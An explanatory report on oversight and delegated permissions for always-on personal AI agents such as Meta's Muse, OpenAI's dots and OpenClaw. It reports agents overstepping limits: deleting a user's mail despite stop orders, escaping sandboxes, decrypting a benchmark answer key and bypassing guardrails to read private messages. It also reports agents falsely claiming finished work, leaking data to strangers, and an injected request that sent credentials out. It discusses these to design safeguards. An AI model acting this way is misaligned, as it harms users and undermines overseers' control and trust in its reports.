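# Oversight and delegated permissions for always-on personal AI agents

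## What is an always-on personal agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

A personal agent is an AI system that pursues one person's goals by using a computer and that person's accounts. It can read and send email, fill in forms, book travel and pay for things. An always-on agent keeps working after the person closes the app and starts some tasks without being asked. Hobbyists were running open-source agents of this sort early in 2026, and by the autumn Meta and OpenAI had launched their own. Overseeing such an agent means keeping it within the limits its user has set, whether the user checks it or other software does so on the user's behalf.

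The direct predecessor of these products acted only when a user typed a request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a system that completed tasks "using its own computer", such as planning a Japanese breakfast and buying the ingredients. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford, who worked on the system, said that users started every task at that point, but that in future the agent should do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". About fourteen months after ChatGPT agent came out, Meta launched Muse (8 September 2026) and OpenAI launched dots (29 September 2026), which both do some things without being asked.

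### Four properties

An always-on personal agent has its own computer, access to accounts, the ability to act without a prompt, and a lasting memory.

The computer is often a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a complete computer, with its own operating system, files and browser, inside a larger physical one. A program in one virtual machine cannot ordinarily read the files of another, so a company can run many people's agents on the same hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a dedicated virtual machine that houses both the agent and its user's data. This isolation protects files inside and outside the virtual machine, but it doesn't prevent the agent from sending an ill-judged email.

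Access to accounts depends on credentials, which prove a right of access. They include passwords, login cookies (small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a browser that has already signed in) and access tokens. When a user connects a calendar to an agent, the calendar service typically asks the user to sign in and then issues the agent's software a token, a long string of characters that the software presents with each later request. The service can restrict the token to reading the calendar, and can cancel it without changing the user's password. But most tokens work for whoever holds them, so someone who steals one can use it to get the same access as the agent.

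Always-on agents differ in how much they do without a prompt. Muse keeps working on a long task after its user closes the app, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a dot goes further, searching for ways to help even when it has no assigned task. OpenAI calls this proactive research. During this research, the dot has read-only access to its owner's apps, so it cannot send messages or change anything.

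A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it stores notes and gives them to the model later. OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent, keeps these notes in ordinary text files and a small database. NHIMG's *OpenClaw exposes why autonomous agent governance is breaking IAM* points out that the notes can hold instructions and boundaries as well as facts. Changing the notes can therefore change what the agent does in later sessions.

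None of the four properties is new on its own. Backup scripts have run unprompted for decades, and password managers hold credentials. Always-on agents are new in combining all four with a model that chooses its own next step. The table compares three agents on these properties. The details on OpenClaw's hardware and accounts come from *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026).

| Agent | Own computer | Accounts | Acting without a prompt | Lasting memory | Described by |
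|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Dedicated virtual machine in the cloud | Email and other apps the user connects; payment through Link, a digital wallet | Works on after the app closes; makes unprompted suggestions | Keeps personal details; deletes specific ones on request | Meta |
| Dots | Cloud computer the user can open at any time; the user's laptop, with permission | More than 4,000 apps | Searches for useful work with read-only access | Learns preferences from feedback; carries context between channels | Riley |
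| OpenClaw | The user's own hardware or a cheap rented server | Messaging, calendar, email, files | The user can largely leave it to work alone | Text files and a database that persist across sessions | MK, NHIMG |

Availability is still changing. Muse started in the United States. It reached the UK in November on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp (Levytam, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, 2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU release on 7 December. Dots went first to subscribers to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium plans. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved to a foundation and stayed open source.

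Two other products are similar to this group. MK counts Google's Gemini Spark among the agents that run errands, read email and shop for their users. Anthropic's Claude Cowork only loosely fit the definition when it began in January 2026, because it was a desktop tool that worked through files in a folder the user had picked, on a task the user had set.

### One cycle of work

Riley tells of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. In outline, an agent gets through a job like that as follows:

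1. A timer runs out, or an event such as a new email arrives, and the surrounding software starts the model.
2. The software assembles the model's working text. This contains the standing instructions, some stored notes about the user, a list of the available tools and whatever triggered the start.
3. The model writes out a proposed action, for instance a search of sent mail for invoices to that publication.
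4. Software outside the model carries out the search, using a credential where the service demands one, and adds the result to the working text. The model reads the result and proposes another action. This exchange repeats until the job is finished or the agent needs an answer from the user.
5. The software records what happened, and the model may save notes for later.
6. The model stops running until the next timer or event. Some agents also use the quiet time for memory consolidation, a scheduled process that merges, rewrites and deletes stored notes.

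The cycle matters for control in part because the model works from whatever the software loaded at the start, which may differ from what the user believes is there. OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and boundaries in a file called SOUL.md. A beginner's guide to OpenClaw, *Day 1 make it yours*, tells users to start a fresh session after editing this file so that the new version loads, and warns that by default the software cuts off anything beyond 20,000 characters. A user could therefore write a clear rule that never loads because it falls past that limit.

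The other is the gap between proposing an action and carrying it out. A model produces only text, so another program has to send an email for it, and that program can be built not to send it. A developer can put an action reviewer in this gap. The reviewer is separate software that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse and dots both have one.

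Agents are also more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty of them. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, such a system would complete all twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Models have improved a lot since he said this in February 2026, but better models are also given longer tasks. At 99.5% accuracy per step, an agent would complete a twenty-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a two-hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Agents do catch some of their own errors, so these figures illustrate how risk grows with task length and aren't a forecast for any product.

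### What reading the answer used to do

A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it. If the chatbot drafts a rude email, the user still has to copy it, address it and press send. This is a fairly strong form of oversight, though people seldom think of it that way. The user can inspect every output before it takes effect, and can stop a bad one by doing nothing. The check is imperfect, because people paste in text they have barely skimmed.

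With an agent, the user loses that opportunity unless somebody builds it back in. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe told Goldman how he had an agent get his clothes to the dry cleaner. It contacted the cleaner, arranged the logistics over several emails, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup, and notified him when the job was done. The errand went well, but if the agent had sent the cleaner a wrong address or an unwise promise about price, the cleaner would have received it long before Greenstein heard anything.

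A chatbot does nothing while its user sleeps, but an always-on agent keeps acting unattended, meaning that no person is watching or available to answer. The user's silence alone doesn't stop it. Greenstein thought it reasonable to let an agent scan LinkedIn messages or track news overnight, but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. A reply to a customer commits him to something, unlike reading, which leaves the outside world unchanged. OpenAI makes a similar distinction by making a dot's unprompted research read-only.

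Goldman found that some early users made up for the lost check by reading logs, reviewing outputs and stepping in before things went wrong. This takes the user's attention, which largely defeats the purpose of software meant to work while they sleep.

### Borrowed authority

An agent working in a user's mailbox has only the authority that the user has lent it. The safeguards for agents still rely on two old ideas from computer security about lent authority.

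The first is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, because a program with few privileges does less harm when it goes wrong. OpenAI's help page for its 2025 agent, *ChatGPT agent*, applies this principle by advising users to enable only the apps that the current task needs and to avoid open-ended requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

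Least privilege fits an always-on agent badly because it assumes a known job. Such an agent is more or less meant to handle everything, and nobody can list in advance the privileges it will need next month to help in ways the user hasn't requested. Much of the difficulty in granting permissions to these agents comes from this uncertainty.

The second idea is the confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks, or leads by accident, into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy named it in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form. The compiler had permission to write in a certain system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of a file in that directory, which happened to hold the computer company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote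 them. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to record that its permission was for keeping statistics and not for carrying out users' requests.

A personal agent is unusually vulnerable to the confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler kept file names separate from its own code, but a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts are instructions. Prompt injection occurs when that inference fails and the agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as instructions. If the agent can read the user's documents and also send mail, a message from outside may be able to make it use both abilities for the sender's purposes.

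The damage therefore depends as much on what the agent can reach as on how easily its model is manipulated. *OpenClaw Architecture*, by theagentstack, makes this argument about OpenClaw. It expects input to influence the model, and treats injection as a security problem when it gets past a real boundary such as an approval or an access check. It is then useful for a builder to ask what authority the system can still use once hostile text has arrived. This seems right for designing defences, but it is less reassuring for a user whose agent holds broad permissions for good reasons, because the hostile text then has no boundary left to cross.

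### Before, during and after

A person can exercise control over an agent's action before it happens, while it is happening, or once it is over.

Users control an agent beforehand by setting permissions. Each permission has a scope, which limits the accounts, operations, recipients, amounts and times it covers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can permit reading separately from writing and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise says that users define what a dot can do on its own. A standing permission covers future actions that the user has not individually seen, and an agent that works at night cannot do much without one.

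A permission in this sense is a rule that software enforces, which makes it stronger than a sentence in the agent's instructions. According to the OpenClaw guide, the model usually follows a line like "I ask before deleting" in SOUL.md, but real confirmation prompts come from a separate approval mechanism. The two look alike to a user, who has told the agent to ask first in both cases.

Control during the action means approving it or stopping it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* described a 2025 agent that asked permission before any action with consequences and let the user interrupt, take over the browser or stop the task at any time. These controls depend on someone being at the screen. When an agent runs unattended, a request for approval either waits until the user returns or goes to an action reviewer. Asking more often doesn't help,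 because people who must approve every small action can start to approve reflexively, as Meta's executives told Axios. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention a person gives each request as requests multiply. Every product therefore needs a confirmation threshold, a rule for which actions require the user's approval first. Meta requires approval for sending an email and making a purchase.

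After an agent has acted, control depends on keeping records and being able to undo actions. An audit trail links each action to the permission that allowed it and to its effect. Meta promises users a complete trail of what Muse has done and what it plans to do, so they can also check its plans before it acts. Some actions are easier to undo than others. A user can usually restore a deleted file from the bin or move a meeting back. Reversing a purchase depends on the seller, though Meta has arranged for Muse to be covered by Link's purchase protections, which include no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible items. Nothing comparable exists for a confidential document sent to the wrong person. Revocation, which means withdrawing a permission, for example by disconnecting the mailbox, prevents further messages of this kind but doesn't recall the one already sent.

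The forgotten invoice involved the first two of these. The dot found the omission because it had read access, and it needed the tester's approval before it could send the invoice. If the dot had sent the publication a wrong figure at three in the morning, the tester would have had a log entry of it and would have had to email the publication about the mistake.

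## What goes wrong when these agents work unattended?

*How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists three sources of risk from agents. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may also reach the agent through the files, tools or network connections it uses. Ordinary software faults should be added to these three, because a personal agent also depends on timers, logins and buttons that can fail as they do in any app.

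Many incidents have more than one cause. In the best-known case, a user trusted her agent too soon, the agent's software apparently lost her instruction, and she could not stop it from her phone.

### Carelessness, and Summer Yue's inbox

Anthropic's examples of careless use include asking an agent to bypass a check the user finds annoying and running a destructive command without understanding it. A less obvious kind of carelessness is trusting an agent with important work because it did well on easy work.

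In February 2026, Summer Yue gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her real email inbox. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had been running OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and it had handled a test mailbox for weeks without trouble. According to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway.

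Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". HackerNoon's *Your agent doesnt need to be malicious to ruin your day* reports that she killed the agent's processes there by hand.

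News reports disagree about what the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it was the entire inbox, HackerNoon said hundreds of emails, and Axios, months later, said files on Yue's Mac. The screenshot shows a command to move old messages to Gmail's bin, except those on a keep list. Gmail normally holds binned messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover them.

Yue blames context compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary written by a model. This happens when the session nears the limit of how much text the model can read at once. The model then works without any detail that the summary left out. Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that her original instruction was lost in the process.

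This is her own reconstruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents it as something she believes, and the website CoClaw notes that the public evidence doesn't independently confirm it. Her account does fit how OpenClaw works. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents in use, explains that the software adds certain instruction files to the text the model reads at every turn. A rule in one of those files survives compaction, but an instruction typed in a chat survives only if the summary or the agent's notes preserve it. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before each compaction, but if Yue is right, the agent didn't save her instruction.

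Her explanation would also account for the weeks of success, because the test mailbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. If so, this fault could not have appeared there however long she tested.

A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three orders to stop. Intelligibberish (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, suggested using the command "/stop". Software outside the model can act on such a command at once, whereas an ordinary chat message is only more text for the model to read and may have to wait until the model finishes its current run of actions. This is the most likely reason her messages had no effect, though her posts don't confirm this.

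A programmer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. She added that "alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment" and that her success with the test mailbox had made her overconfident. She is a little hard on herself, because her instruction was clear and sensible. But she had no limit in place that would hold if the instruction dropped out of the model's context. She wanted only suggestions, and an agent with read-only access could have made them without being able to delete anything.

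### Going beyond the task

An agent's action is overeager when it goes beyond the task in order to finish it. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, to complete a task. Models have also searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. In each case the model was still pursuing the goal it was given.

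Anthropic argues that better models don't necessarily bring less risk. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are more likely to reach a goal by a route nobody foresaw, getting past "restrictions nobody thought to write down". People also give stronger models more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Failures have become less likely but could do more damage. The argument rests on examples, not counts, so it doesn't establish that total harm has grown. It is still a good reason not to treat a more capable model as a safeguard in itself.

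Meta's employees ran into something similar while testing Muse, according to internal posts that Katie Paul of Reuters reported on launch day. When a tester asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. One employee, by contrast, found Muse so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia. Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about the specific incidents, but Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said that nobody could rule out mistakes and that Meta had put off an April release to make Muse more secure.

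The complaints continued after launch. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes an employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial setup. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings.

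Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In a fuller reply, reported in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm their choice again in a settings screen. But another employee had found notification access switched on by default. Even if Meta is right about the settings, users who let an app see notifications may not realise that these include the text of encrypted chats, and there was no written rule against reading that text there.

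There are similar stories about other software and companies. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reports an allegation that Muse copied a user's Apple Messages despite instructions not to. This is one user's account, but in November Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over agents' use of their data. Paul also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases of their agents unexpectedly hacking other companies.

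### False reports and invented news

An agent can also fail at a task and report success. *Agents of Chaos* documents this better than most sources because the researchers could compare the agents' reports with the state of the machines.

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could run any command and edit their own standing instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to break them. The paper describes eleven cases of failure and several attacks that the agents resisted.

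People started most of the agents' actions in this study. OpenClaw has agents check in every 30 minutes in the background and lets them schedule jobs, but these agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal on their own. They tended to ask for instructions, even when their owners had told them to work autonomously. The study is therefore stronger evidence about agents with real accounts and memories than about agents working unattended.

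In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after she approved the idea twice, it reset its whole local email setup. This went far beyond a reasonable response. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the agent's email himself.

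Another of Ash's false assurances was harder to spot. A researcher demanded that it erase personal details from its memory. Ash deleted them from its files and told him the record was gone, but the details were still in the text of its current session. Ash later correctly explained the difference between its files and the session, but by then this looked like an excuse.

An agent's report can also be true but omit what the owner most needs to know. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed problems, including wasted resources, but left the existing programs running. In a related test, two agents were told to keep answering each other and did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word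 fragments a model reads and writes).

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, up to April 2026, of agents that do sloppy work and oversell it. The researcher mostly uses Anthropic's models, often on long tasks that are hard to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes the problem more common and more visible. Much of a personal agent's overnight work is also tedious to check, and a user told that 300 emails are now in the right folders will seldom open the folders to confirm it.

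Muse has sent users apparently false information. Paul reports that during one employee's regular chats about tides and fishing weather, Muse sent him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Others got messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

A member of Meta's Superintelligence team thought instead that Muse was hallucinating, or making things up, because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the bank balances or revealed somebody else's, but Ma later described the out-of-context messages as confirmed hallucinations. If the team member is right, the fault comes partly from making the agent proactive, because a model prompted to start a conversation when it has nothing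 to report may invent something.

### Strangers and deceived users

In *Agents of Chaos*, outsiders often needed no technical skill to misuse the agents, which did most of what anyone asked if it didn't look harmful. The agents were confused deputies of a simple kind, using their owners' authority for other people. One agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be short of time, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Someone using the owner's display name failed to fool Ash in one conversation but succeeded in a new one, where Ash had no record of the first attempt.

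The agents did resist some attacks. One refused every attempt to make it spread malicious instructions to other agents, whether the instructions came in disguised text, an image or a fake system command. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attack doesn't prove an agent safe. Several of the researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

An attacker can also work through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send credentials to an outside destination. Claude carried out the request in 24 of 25 runs.

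Claude's defences against prompt injection rely heavily on detecting text that pulls the agent away from what the user wants. In this exercise the harmful request came from the user, so nothing looked out of place. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. A model that was more suspicious of its own user might catch some of these requests, but it would probably also refuse much legitimate work.

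Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked. These would keep credentials where the agent cannot read them and block it from sending data out, whatever the user appears to want. Such limits also have gaps. In another case, data left through a destination Anthropic had approved.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Harmful text can also get into an agent's stored notes, and the software would then reload it at every start.

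### Ordinary software faults

Some of the complaints in Paul's launch-day report could have been about any new app. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had to keep logging back in, sometimes several times in a few minutes. An employee who had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. It also ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason.

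Faults like these matter more when nobody is watching, because a person waiting for tickets can't tell whether the agent has found none or has stopped looking. Scheduled tasks also failed often in *Agents of Chaos*, partly because of bugs that a newer version of OpenClaw addressed, and someone usually had to notice and restart them. The model's provider can interrupt the work too. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai.

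A flaw in a feature built around an agent can expose private data even when the model makes no mistake. In October 2026, researchers were able to open 6,800 Muse conversations that users had shared, some containing internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Giving each user a separate virtual machine does little to protect conversations that have already left it.

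Other faults let attackers in. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making it ask first.

### Anecdotes and rates

Most of this evidence shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Yue's inbox is a single case. Paul reviewed more than two dozen posts about Muse, many of them from an employee group for reporting problems. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads, but nobody outside Meta knows how many tasks the employees who complained had given it, so the posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. There is no known rate for false reports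 of finished work, invented messages or instructions lost in compaction.

Anthropic does give figures, each of which answers a fairly narrow question:

- Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests for permission that they saw. Anthropic treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't reveal how many of the approvals were mistakes.
- An action reviewer in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they take effect, so roughly one in six gets through. How many actions are overeager to begin with is unknown, and a user therefore can't work out how often to expect one.
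- On a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try. After 100 tries, with the attacker adapting along the way, the figure was 5–6%. An agent that reads its user's incoming mail all year gives outsiders many tries, so the higher figure is the more relevant one.
- The 24 successes in 25 runs came from repeating one prompt. They show that the model followed that request reliably, and leave open how it would respond to others.

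The approval and overeagerness figures come from a tool for programmers. They may not carry over to a personal agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card, because its users have different skills and its mistakes have different consequences.

The table sets out the main failures, what caused them and the kinds of safeguard that bear on each.

| Failure | Cause | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
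| The agent deletes real mail after losing the instruction to ask first | User's overconfidence; context compaction, by Yue's account | Read-only access; approval that software enforces; a stop command that works outside the model |
| The agent reads an app that the user never connected | Overeager action; a permission broader than the user realised | Narrower scope; an action reviewer |
| The agent reports work that it hasn't done | Model misbehaviour | An audit trail that records actual effects |
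| The agent sends the user invented news | Model misbehaviour, apparently set off by prompts to engage the user | Fewer unprompted messages; a record of where each fact came from |
| The agent hands private data to a stranger | Outside attacker; poor checks on who is asking | Verified identity; limits on recipients |
| The agent follows a harmful request from a deceived user | Outside attacker working through the user | Isolation; credentials out of the agent's reach; limits on outgoing data |
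| Background work continues with no end | Model misbehaviour; no end condition | Expiry dates; revocation that reaches running and queued work |
| Monitoring stops without notice | Software fault | An alert from separate software when a scheduled job doesn't run |
| Outsiders can open shared conversations | Software fault | Security testing; access controls on shared pages |

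## How can a user grant an agent only part of their authority?

Read-only access would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. But many services offer only a few coarse permissions, and even a very detailed permission leaves out much of what the user wants.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish a grant from an approval. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. For example, a user makes a grant by connecting a mailbox to an agent and gives an approval by tapping "Allow" on one email.

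### What a permission can limit

A permission for a personal agent can limit six things:

- **Account.** A user may want help with a personal mailbox and none with the work one, even if the same company runs both.
- **Operation.** Reading, drafting, sending and deleting are separate powers. A user can throw away a bad draft but can't take back a sent email.
- **Recipient.** An agent might be free to write to the user's accountant and nobody else.
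- **Amount.** This usually means money, but a cap on the number of files or messages works too. With a cap of 20 deletions a day, Yue would have lost 20 emails.
- **Duration.** The permission may cover one night, one trip or an indefinite period.
- **Purpose.** The user allows the action for a particular reason, such as filing a tax return.

Limits on purpose are the hardest of these to enforce. Software can check an address against a list or a price against a cap, but it can't check what an email is for. Norm Hardy's compiler, the original example of a confused deputy, had the same problem.

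Meta gives Muse users settings for several of these limits. Axios mentions finer permissions within a single service, in addition to the limits by task, service, transaction and period. Fast Company Middle East reports that users choose whether Muse can only read email or also send it.

Dots are part of ChatGPT, where the settings for connected apps work differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. ChatGPT can ask before it reads or changes anything, ask only before changes, approve low-risk actions by itself, or carry out every supported action without asking. The user can choose a different level for each connected account. These levels mostly determine when ChatGPT asks, and do little to restrict recipients or amounts. At the third level, OpenAI decides what counts as low risk. Users of dots can also set preferences through Custom Rules, which could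 presumably name a recipient or an amount.

The table compares these settings with the permissions that Gmail itself offers to outside software.

| Limit | Muse | ChatGPT apps and dots | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Separate permission for each service | Separate level for each connected account | One mailbox per sign-in |
| Operation | Reading separate from writing; for email, read only or also send | Asks before everything, before changes or before riskier actions, as the user chooses | Read-only and send-only permissions; the drafting permission includes sending |
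| Recipient | Not among the limits Axios lists | Not part of the four levels | No limit |
| Amount | Permission for a single transaction | Dots ask before a payment | Not applicable |
| Duration | A chosen period | A saved level stays until the user changes it | Software can renew its access until the user withdraws it |
| Purpose | Permission for a single task | Custom Rules may describe one | No limit |

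### What the service can enforce

The settings in an agent's app are separate from the permissions the agent holds at a service. According to OpenAI's help page, its permission levels don't change the access a provider has granted. If a user chooses the level that asks before making changes, but the mail provider has issued a token that also allows sending, only OpenAI's software stops the agent from sending mail without approval.

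Most large services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to an account without sharing their password. The software can request only permissions from a fixed list that the service publishes. On Gmail's list, every permission that allows drafting also allows sending. Microsoft Outlook's permission to read and write mail excludes sending but includes deleting, so a user who wants an agent only to write drafts still has to grant too much.

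Some services offer no way to grant only part of a user's authority. An older mail server may accept only a password, which opens the whole mailbox. Signing in to an ordinary website also gives full access to the account, and dots have been able to do this with saved logins since 2 December. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The website treats the dot as the user, with all of the user's powers, so OpenAI adds its own limits. A dot should ask before a payment or booking, and the user must take over to change a password or transfer money.

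If a service offers only full access, something else must enforce any narrower limit. In Muse, an action reviewer called Sentinel does this. Every interaction with the outside world passes through Sentinel, and the agent "can't override" it, according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. Such a system could hold a token with full access to a mailbox and still block the agent from sending any email.

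Researchers have built several such enforcers, which Zhou and Zhang compare. Progent checks the details of each tool call an agent makes, so it could reject an email whose recipient isn't on a list. ceLLMate intercepts a browser's requests to websites, which helps where a site has no permissions of its own. To block a purchase, though, it needs a description of which of a shop's many requests completes the purchase, and somebody has to write that description and keep it current.

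Whatever enforces the limits also has to cover every route to the data. Muse, for example, reached Signal messages without going through Meta's tool for connecting apps. The safest approach is to request the narrowest access token the service offers and let the agent's software enforce the remaining limits. If the software fails, the token still restricts what the agent can do.

### Passing authority to a helper

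Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. A travel agent program might ask one helper to search for flights and another to fill in the booking form. Let A be the set of everything the user may do. The user gives the agent a set B, and the agent gives its helper a set C. Authority narrows along the chain if

C ⊆ B ⊆ A,

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". If the agent may read and send personal mail, it can let a helper read that mail, but it can't let the helper delete any. A helper's permission also can't outlast the agent's own. Computer scientists call this narrowing attenuation.

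A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets anyone who holds it add restrictions but not remove them. Each restriction changes the token's signature through a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. An agent can therefore add "read only" and "expires in ten minutes" to a copy and pass it to a helper without contacting the service. The helper can't get more authority from the token than the agent had, but the agent's own permissions may have been wrong to begin with.

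The rule about subsets also fails to limit total spending. An agent with $400 could give two helpers permission to spend $400 each. Each permission is within the agent's own, yet together the helpers could spend $800. The software has to keep a running total shared by the agent and its helpers. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks budgets and past actions for this reason, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. If it checked the balance for two requests at the same moment, it might count the same $400 as available for both.

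Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that ordinary OAuth tokens handle chains of agents poorly, because a token's contents stay fixed after the service issues it and a chain needs several tokens nested inside one another. They propose treating a delegation as a contract whose terms the software checks at every request. In their example, an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. With a fixed token, the agent could keep reading after it left the network, but in their system its next request would fail.

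The system stores people, agents and resources as points in a graph, joined by relations such as "owns" or "acts for". When an agent asks to open a document, the system looks for a chain of delegations that leads back to a person with access to it. It checks that the conditions on each link currently hold and that the document falls within the delegated scope. It also applies the organisation's existing rules, so the agent can't do anything that person may not do.

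Contracts of this kind can contain several sorts of term:

- A conditional delegation works only in certain circumstances, such as on the company network or on secure hardware.
- A time-limited delegation ends by itself. Ibrahim and Li give the example of one that lasts ten seconds, which is long enough for a single request.
- A depth-limited delegation restricts how many times agents can pass the authority on. With a depth of one, the user's agent can employ a helper but the helper can't employ another.
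- A group-approved delegation needs the consent of several people. Two partners with a joint account might both have to agree before an agent spends from it.

Granting an agent partial authority only works if a service can tell the agent from its user. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) proposed extending OAuth with credentials that identify the user, the agent and the delegation between them. A shop could then see that an agent was placing an order, for whom, and within what limits. When a dot signs in to a website with its owner's saved login, the login itself doesn't give the site this information.

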